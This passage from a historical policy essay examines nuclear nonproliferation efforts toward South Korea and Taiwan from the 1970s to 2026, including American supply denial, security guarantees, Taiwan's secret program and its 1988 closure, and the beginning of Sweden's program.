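Chun Doo-hwan, the general who took power after Park's assassination, did more to dismantle the program than Park had. In September 1980 his government closed the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), the country's only nuclear research centre. It soon reopened the institute as the Korea Advanced Energy Research Institute and laid off many scientists and engineers. In 1981 the Agency for Defense Development dismissed a third of its missile staff. KAERI avoided fuel-cycle research for most of the decade, and the word "Atomic" was not restored to its name for almost nine years.

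Chun had come to power through a coup and violent repression, and wanted American recognition. Ronald Reagan received him in Washington in February 1981 and confirmed that American troops would stay. Han treats the closures as Chun's side of an exchange, as do Hayes and Moon. The evidence for a deliberate bargain is mostly the timing. Han also cites a memoir in which Chun's successor, Roh Tae-woo, recalled Chun saying that he had stopped the nuclear and missile programs by laying people off and breaking up the organisations. If these accounts are right, the inducement was partly American support for a dictatorship, which other governments may not want to offer.

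### The removal of American nuclear weapons

The United States eventually removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea. President George H. W. Bush announced the removal in September 1991, hoping that North Korea would show restraint in return. That November, with American encouragement, South Korea promised not to produce or possess nuclear weapons. It also said it would forgo enrichment and reprocessing plants, even for peaceful purposes. North Korea accepted the same limits in the Joint Declaration on the Denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula, which took effect in February 1992.

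South Korea did not restart its weapons program when the United States withdrew its nuclear weapons, although the earlier plan to remove them had alarmed Park. One likely reason is that American troops stayed, whereas Carter had planned to withdraw the ground forces as well. South Korea may also have been less worried because it was much richer than the North by then and the Soviet Union was collapsing.

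The Joint Declaration did not restrain North Korea. Han points out that it lacked inspection provisions to enforce its ban, and North Korea threatened to leave the NPT in 1993. South Korea remained bound by the declaration while the North was breaking it.

### The experiments admitted in 2004

In 2004 South Korea disclosed several nuclear experiments that its scientists had carried out without telling the IAEA. The country was then about to give inspectors much fuller information under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that extends their powers. The scientists had tried chemical enrichment of uranium between 1979 and 1981, separated plutonium in the early 1980s and enriched uranium with lasers in 2000.

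The quantities were tiny. In its report that November, the IAEA put the plutonium at about 0.7 grams, less than a ten-thousandth of the 8 kilograms it counts as a significant quantity. The laser experiments produced about 200 milligrams of uranium, enriched to 10 percent on average and 77 percent at most. This uranium contained roughly 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity.

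The dates are more troubling, because the plutonium experiment followed Chun's closures and the laser work came eight years after the Joint Declaration. Han writes that South Korea has complied faithfully with the declaration. That claim is defensible if a laboratory experiment does not count as an enrichment "facility", but the laser work was at least contrary to the declaration's purpose. The government said that the scientists had acted without its authorisation. Richard Lawless, who had helped uncover Park's program as a young CIA officer in Seoul, told the Pulitzer Center that the biggest missing piece was why they did it.

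The IAEA's governing board expressed serious concern but did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council. The experiments brought the country no closer to a practical bomb capability, but they suggest that a government can end a weapons program while scientists in its laboratories remain interested in the techniques.

### The Washington Declaration and public opinion

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and later built missiles intended to reach American cities. The missiles gave South Koreans reason to doubt, as de Gaulle had, that an American president would risk American cities for an ally. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might acquire its own nuclear weapons if the threat grew.

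That April Yoon and President Joe Biden adopted the Washington Declaration. Biden promised to make every effort to consult South Korea before any use of nuclear weapons on the peninsula, though the decision to use American weapons still belongs to the American president. Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the NPT. The declaration came closer to explicitly trading reassurance for restraint than anything in Kissinger's options paper of November 1975.

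The declaration created a Nuclear Consultative Group, in which the two governments plan how to deter the North. The group has continued since both leaders who founded it left office. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026) gives 7 and 8 December as the dates of the group's seventh meeting, in Washington.

Other signs from Washington have been less reassuring. *韓國民調： 65%支持擁核、近半認同李在明收回「這個」* (詹, 2026) reports that in August 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a large cut in the allies' annual military exercise. The two governments have also postponed their yearly defence ministers' meeting, first expected in October, until early 2027, according to *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027* (Bahk, 2026).

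Between 25 and 27 August, a week after the exercise ended, Gallup Korea asked 1,001 adults by telephone whether they agreed that South Korea should have nuclear weapons. 65 percent said yes and 30 percent said no (김, 2026, *"우리나라도 핵무장 해야" 국민 65%가 찬성*). Agreement was highest among supporters of the conservative People Power Party, at 78 percent, but 60 percent of supporters of President Lee Jae-myung's Democratic Party also agreed. Fear of losing a conventional war does not seem to explain this support, since 70 percent of respondents thought their own forces were stronger than the North's and only 39 percent thought the North might actually start a war.

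The reported poll question did not mention sanctions, the loss of reactor fuel or damage to the alliance, and people who agree with it may not accept those consequences. South Korea could also face American opposition. *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026), in The Korea Times, reports that 71 percent of 1,207 American adults opposed a South Korean bomb in a survey by the Korea Economic Institute of America and YouGov, held between 21 August and 1 September. Another survey, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, suggests that support for nuclear weapons in either Japan or South Korea could rise fast if the other acquired them first, according to Dang's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026).

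### The 2025 understandings

South Korea has long wanted American permission to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel. It argues that it needs somewhere to put its waste and a secure supply of fuel for its 26 reactors and for those it exports. It also objects that Japan has had long-term American consent to reprocess for decades. Its acting foreign minister made a similar complaint to Sneider in 1975.

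When the two countries renegotiated their civil nuclear agreement between 2010 and 2015, Washington declined to give this permission. *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era* (Orta, 2026) explains that American officials feared consent would finish off the Joint Declaration, which they hoped to revive if North Korea returned to talks. The chief American negotiator, Robert Einhorn, described the answer as "not now" rather than never.

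Trump changed the American position after meeting Lee in October 2025. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025) supported "the process that will lead to" South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses and approved the construction of nuclear-powered attack submarines.

| Capability | 2015 agreement | November 2025 fact sheet | Early December 2026 |
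|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | No advance consent, but a joint commission could agree to it, up to 20 percent | American support for a process leading to it, consistent with the 2015 agreement | Talks continue, with no consent |
| Reprocessing | No advance consent, but a ten-year joint study | The same support | Talks continue, with no consent |
| Nuclear-powered submarines | No military use of material covered by the agreement | Approval to build them and a promise to work on finding fuel | Seoul has approved a plan to acquire the first one, without a fuel deal |

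Formal talks did not begin until 2 June 2026. Park (2026), in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, lists three possible routes: a full revision of the civil agreement, a partial amendment or new implementing rules. In September, *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements* (The Korea Times, 2026) still described revision of the agreement as under discussion.

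On 6 November South Korea's arms procurement agency approved a plan for the submarine project to begin in 2027 and put the first boat into service in the late 2030s. The civil agreement forbids military use, so Seoul wants a separate arrangement under Section 91 of the US Atomic Energy Act, which covers military nuclear cooperation. It cites American help with Australia's submarines as a precedent. But Bahk (2026), in *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*, reports that officials have held only one vice-ministerial consultation. Democrats have just won both houses of Congress, and South Korean analysts expect them to examine any fuel agreement more closely.

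### Renewed assurance or greater latent capability

In 1975 American officials threatened to withhold reactor credits unless South Korea gave up its reprocessing plant. The United States now supports, in principle, a path to South Korea having plants of the same general kind. South Korea's capability has not yet changed. It still has no permission to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and it has no submarine fuel.

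Supporters of the new policy can argue that it will reduce South Korea's demand for a bomb. The fact sheet combines fuel-cycle support with a renewed pledge of extended deterrence, and the CIA had expected waning confidence in American protection to strengthen the advocates of nuclear weapons. Permission would also remove the grievance about Japan. Lee is not calling for a bomb, and his national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, insisted that the purposes were purely economic (Financial News, *Wi Sung-lac*, 2025). The negotiations may also discourage loose talk about weapons, since Eliot Kang, a former American non-proliferation official, warned in June that such rhetoric could complicate them (Lee, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*, 2026).

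More than three years after the Washington Declaration, approval of a national bomb stood at 65 percent, which is the main difficulty with this argument. Support might have been higher without the declaration, and governments do not have to follow polls. But the figure gives little sign that assurance has settled the question, and a later president could be less restrained than Lee.

Critics such as Davenport (2025), in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*, point out that the plants would let South Korea produce material for nuclear weapons while its politicians are still debating whether to build any. The 20 percent limit on enrichment offers less protection than it seems to, because reaching that level takes about nine-tenths of the work needed for weapons-grade uranium. Washington could demand the return of its materials and equipment if South Korea misused them, but Davenport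 doubts that it could enforce the demand in time.

South Korea already has most of the other things it would need for a nuclear arsenal, including a large nuclear industry and ballistic missiles powerful enough to carry a warhead. Washington raised its limit on the range of those missiles in stages and abolished it in 2021. In 2018, South Korean nuclear scientists gave the Pulitzer Center estimates of two or three years for building a first bomb. One of them, Hwang Il-soon, thought that with a new reprocessing plant the country could produce enough weapons-grade plutonium for about 20 warheads in a year.

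Both arguments could be right, since a government can want a bomb less and still be able to build one sooner. But the history since 1977 gives the critics' concern more weight. American reassurance has weakened and recovered several times, under Carter, Reagan and Trump, and South Korean interest in a bomb has returned when reassurance weakened. Throughout this period, South Korea has had no plant that could supply the material for a bomb. A Korean enrichment or reprocessing plant could supply it, so the next loss of confidence in American protection could be more dangerous.

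The submarines need not have the same effect, because importing their fuel would not give South Korea the means to make more. Seoul says it wants to buy the fuel from the United States, and its navy chief has said it would be below 20 percent enrichment. IAEA rules allow a state to remove naval fuel from normal safeguards while a submarine is using it, so the two governments would need special arrangements to account for it.

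American decisions elsewhere may make it harder for Washington to refuse South Korea. In July 2026 the United States signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that could allow enrichment there after a two-year study, although Trump then made the deal conditional on Saudi recognition of Israel. Kim (2026), in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*, treats the agreement as a precedent for Seoul. The Korea Times argued in an editorial, *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026), that Washington could not justify offering Saudi Arabia what it had refused South Korea.

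## Taiwan, 1966–1988, from repeated promises to closure

American officials had already had a similar dispute with Taiwan when they confronted Park over the French plant in 1975. Taiwan's government, the Republic of China, had lost the mainland to the communists in 1949 and depended on the United States for its defence. Between 1973 and 1978 it repeatedly promised Washington that it would give up reprocessing and related work, and each time American officials later found signs of further work. The program ended only in 1988, eight years after the American treaty to defend Taiwan expired.

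### The reactor and the 1972 estimate

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. According to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Taiwan's president, Chiang Kai-shek, responded two years later with a secret seven-year project to lay the technical groundwork for a bomb.

American diplomats learned of the project almost at once. In June 1966 a history professor with contacts in the security services told the embassy in Taipei that Chiang was driving it and had overruled a general who considered it "impractical". According to Burr (1999), *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976*, Taiwan then negotiated to buy a heavy-water reactor from the West German company Siemens. The embassy wanted Washington to block the sale, but the State Department replied that it could not do so in good faith if the contract included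 IAEA safeguards. The deal apparently failed because Chiang's science adviser, the physicist Ta-you Wu, argued that the military's plan would cost too much and lead to a confrontation with the United States. Some officers later called Wu a traitor, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997).

In 1969 Canada sold Taiwan a reactor of the same model as the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test. The Taiwan Research Reactor used natural uranium, had a heat output of 40 megawatts and began operating in April 1973. Its owner, the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), presented itself as a civilian laboratory, but the military controlled it. In February 1973 the American embassy learned that Taiwan treated the reactor as a military secret and had no research program that would explain its purpose.

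*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) summarises a CIA estimate of November 1972, which the State Department had requested. The CIA thought that Taiwan intended "to develop the capability to fabricate and test a nuclear device". The new reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year, though Taiwan was unlikely to have a deliverable weapon before 1978. The agency doubted that Taiwan would go on to test a device or stockpile weapons, because a bomb might provoke China and would endanger American support. It later described hedging of this kind in South Korea.

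Two weapons a year was close to the most the reactor could supply. A reactor of this type makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so running at 40 megawatts for 250 days would produce about 10 kilograms. In 1973, State Department scientists gave a more cautious estimate of enough plutonium for one test weapon after a year at full capacity. They added that Taiwan could not use any of it without a way to reprocess the fuel.

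INER was building a "hot lab", a shielded laboratory for handling highly radioactive material, which could do this on a very small scale. Victor Cheng, the secretary general of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council, told American officials that the lab would separate about 300 grams of plutonium a year. At that rate, it would have needed almost 27 years to separate the amount the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb. Taiwan therefore looked abroad for a larger plant.

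### The German plant, 1973

In 1969 the Nixon administration refused to let Taiwan buy an American reprocessing plant. Taiwan also approached France without success, possibly because of the price or because Beijing pressured the French foreign ministry. In November 1972 a West German diplomat told the State Department that Taiwan was discussing a plant with a German company.

Washington complained to both governments. It gave Taiwan fairly mild reasons at first, such as the plant's poor economics and the difficulty of inspecting it. It also offered to support reprocessing Taiwan's fuel abroad. When Taiwan seemed unmoved, Ambassador Walter McConaughy warned that a small local plant could jeopardise the island's nuclear power industry and its wider economy. Cheng had called the plant "small-scale", but American officials had information that it could process 50 tons of fuel a year.

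On 7 February 1973 the American ambassador in Bonn reported that the company, Uhde, had withdrawn from the deal because of pressure from the West German foreign ministry. The next day Taiwan's foreign minister, Shen Chang-huan, told McConaughy that his government had decided not to buy a reprocessing plant. Burr leaves open whether the German withdrawal caused this decision. But Taiwan had lost its seller before it made the promise, so this is a clearer case of supply denial than the French plant in South Korea.

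By October 1973 American officials knew that Taiwan was in contact with Belgian and French companies about another plant. The following month a team of American scientists and diplomats toured Taiwan's nuclear sites, the first of many visits. The team told Shen it had found hints that some people in the government saw reprocessing as a way to keep a military option open, and that American nuclear cooperation was at risk. Shen replied that Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea. William Gleysteen, the embassy's second-ranking diplomat, would not guarantee that this would last and advised going directly to the premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, if trouble recurred.

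Meanwhile, Taiwan's reasons for wanting a bomb were getting stronger. Nixon had visited Beijing in February 1972, and Washington had promised to reduce its forces on the island. In the summer of 1974 the United States removed its nuclear weapons from Taiwan. That autumn the CIA judged that Taiwan was running its nuclear program "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device in about five years.

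### The promises of 1976

Chiang Ching-kuo became Taiwan's effective leader when his father, Chiang Kai-shek, died in 1975. In the summer of 1976, American embassies in Europe reported that Taiwan was again negotiating for reprocessing equipment. At about the same time, Rudolf Rometsch, the head of IAEA safeguards, inspected the reactor and nearby laboratories and found reason to suspect secret reprocessing work.

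In September the State Department said it had "conclusive evidence" that INER was secretly trying to acquire reprocessing technology, and demanded that no reprocessing take place on Taiwan. The foreign ministry promised in a note that the government would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Ambassador Leonard Unger also met Chiang, who tried to blur the issue but agreed to stop the project. The cabinet then repeated the pledge in public. The State Department told Unger not to express satisfaction with any of these assurances, because it intended to keep checking.

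Chiang offered to let American scientists live in Taiwan at his government's expense and work anywhere in its nuclear program. Unger disliked the proposal, partly because it might imply that Washington distrusted the IAEA's inspectors, but he used it to argue for regular visits by American teams.

Within four months the State Department learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch company about reprocessing. When Unger raised this in January 1977, the vice foreign minister appeared "bewildered", and may not have known about it, but promised to look into it. American officials came to believe that some scientists and officers were continuing weapons-related work regardless of what the political leadership had promised, so a promise from Chiang alone would not be enough, even if it was sincere.

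### The exit port and the 1977 terms

An American team inspected the nuclear sites again that January. Unger concluded from its report that INER was carrying out an apparent government decision to acquire the means to make a nuclear explosive. In March an official, probably an IAEA inspector, told a member of the team about the discovery of an exit port, not covered by IAEA safeguards, in the pond where the Taiwan Research Reactor's used fuel rods cooled.

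An unwatched opening would let operators remove some rods for reprocessing without the inspectors seeing. The inspectors found no proof that anyone had done so. They blamed the gap more on Taiwan's lack of cooperation than on weaknesses in the safeguards. The team also found deceptive practices at the reactor that suggested possible diversion.

President Carter's new administration decided it needed more than another pledge about reprocessing. On 26 March the State Department told Unger to demand that Taiwan redirect its whole nuclear research program, and the two governments settled the terms in secret notes that spring. The department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978) quotes the most important provision, known as Point Three, and its paper *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977) describes several others. The table below compares the main terms, including some known only from the American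 demands, with what happened later.

| Subject | American terms in 1977 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel-cycle work | End all work involving or leading to weapons-usable material, including the development of enrichment and heavy-water production | Laser enrichment research came to light in 1978, and a secret reprocessing plant in the 1980s |
| Existing laboratories | Convert them to other uses | INER closed its hot lab, but 15 months later had not converted a laboratory designed to make plutonium metal |
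| Taiwan Research Reactor | Stop it until both sides agreed on its used fuel, safeguards and research | It stopped in 1977 and restarted in 1978 |
| Plutonium | Transfer all of it to the United States | Most of the reactor's used fuel, with plutonium inside, was still in Taiwan in 1988 |
| Access | Unlimited American access to all nuclear facilities, on a continuing basis | American teams visited often, but the head of the military research institute resisted a visit in 1978 |

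These severe conditions gave the United States, Taiwan's protector, inspection rights well beyond the IAEA's, whereas Argentina and Brazil later gave such rights to each other. At first Taiwan largely complied. It cancelled the Dutch deal and shut the reactor, officially for routine maintenance. Only a few INER officials knew that this explanation was a cover story. Unger described the leadership's effort to comply as "honest, albeit reluctant".

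Unger also reported discontent among Taiwan's nuclear officials and recommended that Washington help the "moderates" by treating Cheng well on a coming visit to discuss a licence for Taiwan's first power reactor. This was a small attempt to use a civil reward to change the balance inside the program. The embassy warned in June that Taiwan's underlying fears about its security would remain an argument for a bomb.

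### Lasers and the threat of 1978

The next dispute began in July 1978, when another American team visited the Chungshan Institute of Science and Technology, the military body behind the original weapons project. Its director, a General Tang, did not want the team there and did not support the government's statements against nuclear weapons. The visit raised suspicions of a secret enrichment program, including research on the laser method that later made the United States suspicious of South Korea.

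By then Congress had passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required an end to nuclear exports in certain cases. On 5 September the State Department sent Unger a letter from Secretary of State Cyrus Vance to Chiang, now president. Vance wrote that the laser work had put in doubt American support for a pending export licence for two more Taiwanese power reactors. He warned that if scientists raised such doubts again, Washington would have to consider ending nuclear exports. He accepted that the laser work had not been a deliberate attempt to get around the 1977 agreement, since the work's status had been unclear. The State Department now removed that uncertainty by asking Taiwan to do no more such work, at home or abroad.

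Unger had never seen Chiang so annoyed. The president complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". But within about a week he replied that his government had "no intention whatsoever to develop nuclear weapons" and was not researching enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production. American intelligence officials found this "highly reassuring". At about that time, they told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that they had no evidence of a weapons program, though some INER projects needed close watching.

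On 15 December Carter announced that the United States would recognise the government in Beijing and end its defence treaty with Taiwan. At a defence symposium shortly afterwards, a senior Taiwanese official said that Taiwan should develop nuclear weapons and "need not keep the promise strictly and suffer", but others at the meeting opposed this. In May 1979 an American team found INER's staff very cooperative and reported no suspicious research.

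### Why the 1977 terms failed

The agreement forced a temporary halt to secret work on weapons design, according to David Albright and Andrea Stricker, who wrote a book-length history of the program. In their summary, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, they also say that the agreement's ambiguities left Taiwan room for interpretation and that it failed on a technical level. The largest technical problem was that the Taiwan Research Reactor kept running, as American documents show.

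In December 1977 Washington offered to let the reactor restart on natural uranium for up to two years while experts studied whether it could use fuel enriched to about 20 percent. Such fuel contains less uranium-238, so the reactor would have produced less plutonium. Taiwan would ship all the used fuel to the United States at its own expense. Until then, the IAEA would measure the rods and seal them in dry storage, and the cooling pond would hold no more than about 50 of them, a quarter of the reactor's load. The two governments could extend the two-year period if conversion proved impractical or events outside Taiwan's control delayed it.

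The temporary arrangement lasted a decade. The State Department's *Chronology of TRR Conversion Spent Fuel Return Program* records that American engineers completed a conversion plan in 1980, and that INER disparaged it and proposed a partial conversion instead. In June 1982, Taiwan agreed in writing for the first time to a work plan for the conversion and the fuel shipments. In about 1980, the U.S. executive branch had even recommended approving an export of heavy water for the reactor, in limited annual amounts, noting that Taiwan had accepted IAEA safeguards.

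In March 1986 John Negroponte, then a senior State Department official, reviewed the results in *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel* (Negroponte 1986). He wrote that the reactor had operated "unabated", discharging 180 used rods a year and leaving about 2,000 in storage. That was about ten full loads of fuel. Removing it all would cost around $100 million, and the two sides had agreed how to share the cost only for the Canadian rods. Negroponte considered the safeguards adequate and expected "very upbeat discussions" with Taiwan that spring.

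The National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014), an index of declassified papers, lists an October 1987 document on delays in moving the fuel and another from 22 December on helping to convert the reactor. The CIA's informant left Taiwan less than a month later. American officials had by then negotiated for ten years over how to remove the plutonium, and the reactor had continued to produce more during that time.

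The terms also dealt mainly with nuclear materials and plants. Calculating how a bomb would explode and running tests with conventional explosives require neither, so military scientists could do much of this work in facilities that American inspectors would not recognise as nuclear.

### Three to six months from a bomb

In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun, the head of the armed forces, ordered the nuclear institute to be ready to produce weapons on three to six months' notice. Albright and Stricker attribute this timeline to the military's belief that Taiwan could not hold out longer than that after a Chinese attack began. Taiwan wanted to be able to build bombs on demand rather than keep finished ones, which would make the program harder for outsiders to detect and easier to deny.

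This was an unusually advanced form of latent capability. Taiwan had decided early on not to conduct a full test, because the island was too small for an underground explosion and a test at sea would have been too provocative. Its scientists relied instead on computer simulations and experiments with high explosives. They designed a small weapon with an oval core, which a Taiwanese fighter would carry inside a modified fuel tank and drop on China. The United States had prevented Taiwan from building suitable ballistic missiles, but it had helped develop the fighter, unintentionally helping Taiwan with a means of delivery.

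Plans for using the weapon were much less developed. Albright and Stricker found little sign of a strategy beyond the hope that announcing a bomb would deter China. Park's government in South Korea had also given designers their orders without working out what the weapons were for.

The remaining obstacle was plutonium. Taiwan had plenty in its used fuel rods, and in the 1980s it began building a secret plant to extract the plutonium. The plant was fairly large, according to Albright and Stricker. Burr mentions only a "hot cell facility", meaning shielded rooms of the kind used in reprocessing, and adds that Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there. Because the plant was unfinished, Taiwan had not met its three-to-six-month goal by January 1988. Cheung reports that experts thought the program was near completion, which may be true of the bomb design but not of the plutonium supply.

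### Chang Hsien-yi and the closure

Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director, told the CIA about much of this. He had joined the program as a young army officer, trained at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and returned to Taiwan in 1977 with an American doctorate to lead work on computer simulations of nuclear explosions. Cheung, who interviewed Chang for CNN in 2025, reports that CIA officers approached him in 1980 during a visit to the United States. Chang became a regular informant in 1984, and for the next four years a CIA officer met him every few months in safe houses around Taipei to check other intelligence and ask about new projects. He also photographed documents for the agency.

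Chang has given several reasons for helping the Americans. He feared that China would attack, because Deng Xiaoping had warned that it would use force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 strengthened his resolve. In a 2017 talk, he said he had also feared that "ambitious politicians" might use the weapons (Taipei Times, 2017). Chang gave these explanations decades later, and many in Taiwan consider him a traitor, so his account may be incomplete.

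The Reagan administration also appears to have worried about who would control the program. Albright and Stricker write that it decided to act in 1987 because Chiang was dying and Taiwan was moving from martial law towards elections. American officials feared that Hau would try to seize power and order the production of bombs.

In January 1988 the CIA took Chang and his family to the United States. Chiang died the same month, and his vice president, Lee Teng-hui, succeeded him. American officials confronted Lee with evidence that Taiwan could not easily deny. They insisted that he sign a memorandum renouncing nuclear weapons research, and that Taiwan dismantle the unfinished plant and permanently close the Taiwan Research Reactor.

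Taiwan complied quickly. By 24 March, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) had reported, citing the *New York Times*, that Taiwan had stopped building the secret plant and shut down the reactor. Workers filled the plant with concrete, using 50 trucks and most of the island's concrete output for the day. American specialists oversaw the removal of the heavy water, which the reactor needed to run. Most of this took less than a year, but shipping out the bulk of the used fuel took several years.

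Unlike the 1977 settlement, the 1988 one closed the reactor instead of regulating it and removed the material needed for a restart. Taiwan also accepted a ban on nuclear research in military programs and on secret military research in nuclear programs. American officials knew what to ask for because they had detailed information from inside INER. The text of Lee's memorandum and many papers from that year remain secret, so historians cannot yet say exactly what Washington threatened.

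### Blocked purchases and threatened supplies

Washington practised supply denial by pressing other countries not to sell Taiwan equipment for a bomb. It also used coercion, threatening to withhold supplies that Taiwan needed for civilian purposes, above all reactor fuel.

Supply denial prevented Taiwan from buying a complete reprocessing plant. The refusals of 1969 and 1973 were probably the most important, because a 50-ton plant from Uhde would have given Taiwan in the 1970s what it was still trying to build in 1987. But Taiwan acquired equipment piece by piece, mainly from European companies, and sent scientists abroad to learn skills they could use at home. According to the 1997 account from the Institute for Science and International Security, the United States gave Taiwan a small amount of separated plutonium for experiments and later demanded it back. Taiwan was also able to get its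 reactor, because Canada and the State Department treated safeguards as sufficient protection.

In 1973 McConaughy linked reprocessing to the future of Taiwan's nuclear power industry, and in 1978 Vance did so more explicitly. This threat became stronger as Taiwan built more reactors. Taiwan had none in commercial operation when Uhde withdrew, but by 1985 it had six, which supplied about half of its electricity. The United States was the main supplier of their enriched fuel. Taiwan also bought most of its advanced weapons from the United States and sent a large share of its exports there. American officials did not need to threaten all of these ties openly, since Taiwan's leaders knew how much they stood to lose.

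The suppliers' refusals may have kept Taiwan from having a working reprocessing plant before Washington could apply its full pressure. That pressure was still necessary because Taiwan could eventually build such a plant itself.

### Pressure after the treaty

Taiwan made its broadest promises in 1977 and 1978, when it expected to lose its defense treaty with the United States, and closed its program in 1988, when it no longer had one. This timing seems odd if governments seek nuclear weapons for security and give them up in return for protection. South Korea, by contrast, suspended its program when American commitments appeared to be recovering.

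*The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr, 2007) offers part of the explanation. Chiang knew in 1978 that Carter was negotiating with Beijing, and that Taiwan would still need American arms and some protection afterwards. While the treaty was in force, Taiwan could argue that the United States had a duty to defend it. Without the treaty, Taiwan depended more on American goodwill, which a secret weapons program put at risk. Most other countries would not sell it major weapons because they did not want to anger Beijing.

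The guarantee had also weakened but not disappeared. The Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed in 1979, promised Taiwan defensive weapons but did not commit the United States to fight for it. In August 1982 Reagan agreed with China to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually. According to the Global Taiwan Institute's *Reagan’s Memo and its Prequel on Arms Sales to Taiwan*, he signed a secret memo the same day telling officials to interpret the agreement as making any reduction depend on China's commitment to a peaceful settlement. The memo gave Taiwan no legal right to protection, but it preserved a relationship that Washington could threaten to end.

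The threat from China added to the pressure. The CIA had pointed out in 1972 that a bomb program, if discovered, might provoke the attack it was meant to deter. Beijing complained privately to Washington about the program, and the two governments later exchanged limited information about it. Burr also points to the secrecy of the American campaign. Chiang ruled an authoritarian state and could give way in private without having to defend himself to voters.

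Albright and Stricker argue that a government can disarm before its security problem is solved, since Taiwan did so without settling its conflict with China or fully trusting the United States to save it. They are right about 1988, when Washington offered Lee no new treaty and China had not given up its claim to the island. This counts against a simple version of the security explanation.

Albright and Stricker's own account suggests some limits to the argument. Taiwan had to choose between relying on the United States and defending itself alone, so it still had a protector, though an uncertain one. They acknowledge that few countries are as exposed to outside pressure as Taiwan was. Taiwan had also not yet acquired a weapon, and an unfinished program is easier to give up than an arsenal that the armed forces already rely on.

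Taiwan's unsolved security problem also made its promises harder to enforce between 1977 and 1988. The embassy had predicted that Taiwan's fears would keep the case for a bomb alive, and the order of 1985 rested on the fear that the island could hold out for only a few months. Pressure could stop particular activities but not remove the motive, so Washington needed inspectors, a well-placed informant and finally the removal of the reactor's heavy water and fuel to make the promises last. A stronger security guarantee might have reduced the need for these measures, though South Korea had a treaty and still tried to build a bomb.

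### Taiwan's position since 1988

Taiwan's official policy is still not to develop nuclear weapons, a position its defence ministry restated in 2016 (Liao 2016, *The position of Taiwan’s military not to develop nuclear weapons stays*). It has no enrichment or reprocessing plant, so it no longer has latent capability as Whitlark and Mehta use the term. In 2014 the White House sent Congress a new civil nuclear agreement that commits Taiwan not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, a promise Washington did not get from South Korea in 2015.

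There is still a case for a deterrent. China now spends about 13 times as much on its armed forces as Taiwan, and some Taiwanese compare their position with that of Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. Alexander Huang, a strategic studies scholar at Tamkang University, told Cheung in 2025 that nuclear weapons would have been a useful bargaining tool with Beijing. Su Tzu-yun of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research replied that precision missiles can now destroy a landing force, which is what the generals once wanted small nuclear weapons for. Some observers also think Taiwan's dominance in making advanced computer chips discourages an invasion. Albright believes a bomb would have made a Chinese attack more likely and might have led Washington to reduce its military aid.

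American leverage has also changed. Taiwan shut down its last operating power reactor in May 2025, so a threat to withhold reactor fuel would have much less effect than it did in 1978, but Taiwan still depends on the United States for most of its advanced weapons. A new nuclear weapons program would also start with almost none of the old one's plants or people, and Albright and Stricker estimated in 2018 that rebuilding them would take several years.

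## Sweden, 1945–1972, a neutral state that gave up its option

Unlike South Korea and Taiwan, Sweden had no defence treaty with the United States. It stayed out of NATO when the alliance formed in 1949 and intended to remain neutral in any war between the two blocs, so Washington had no promise of protection to withdraw. Sweden was also a democracy, and from 1954 its parties and newspapers argued openly about whether to build a bomb. No Swedish government decided to build one. Ministers postponed the question for more than ten years, until Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968.

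### Power and plutonium from the same reactors

Within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Swedish commanders asked the new National Defence Research Agency (FOA) how Sweden might use the technology. The agency's first report, in 1948, was optimistic. Jonter (2019), in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, explains that Sweden had capable scientists and large but low-grade uranium deposits. Sweden also wanted nuclear power, and in 1947 the government set up a company, AB Atomenergi, to develop it. Under a 1949 agreement, FOA took charge of weapons research while Atomenergi was to build reactors and a reprocessing plant. The civil program could then supply plutonium if the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, chose to have nuclear weapons.

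Swedish planners wanted to avoid relying on foreign fuel. American export controls were strict, and the planners thought it would be too difficult to import uranium for a program that might make weapons. They therefore chose heavy-water reactors, which could run on natural uranium from Swedish deposits because heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing far fewer of them than ordinary water does. The same reactors could make weapons-grade plutonium if operators changed the fuel frequently. Plutonium left in a reactor too long partly turns into heavier isotopes, which make a bomb harder to design.

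The American denial of supplies therefore influenced the program from the start. Sweden went ahead anyway but tried to do almost everything at home, which took longer.

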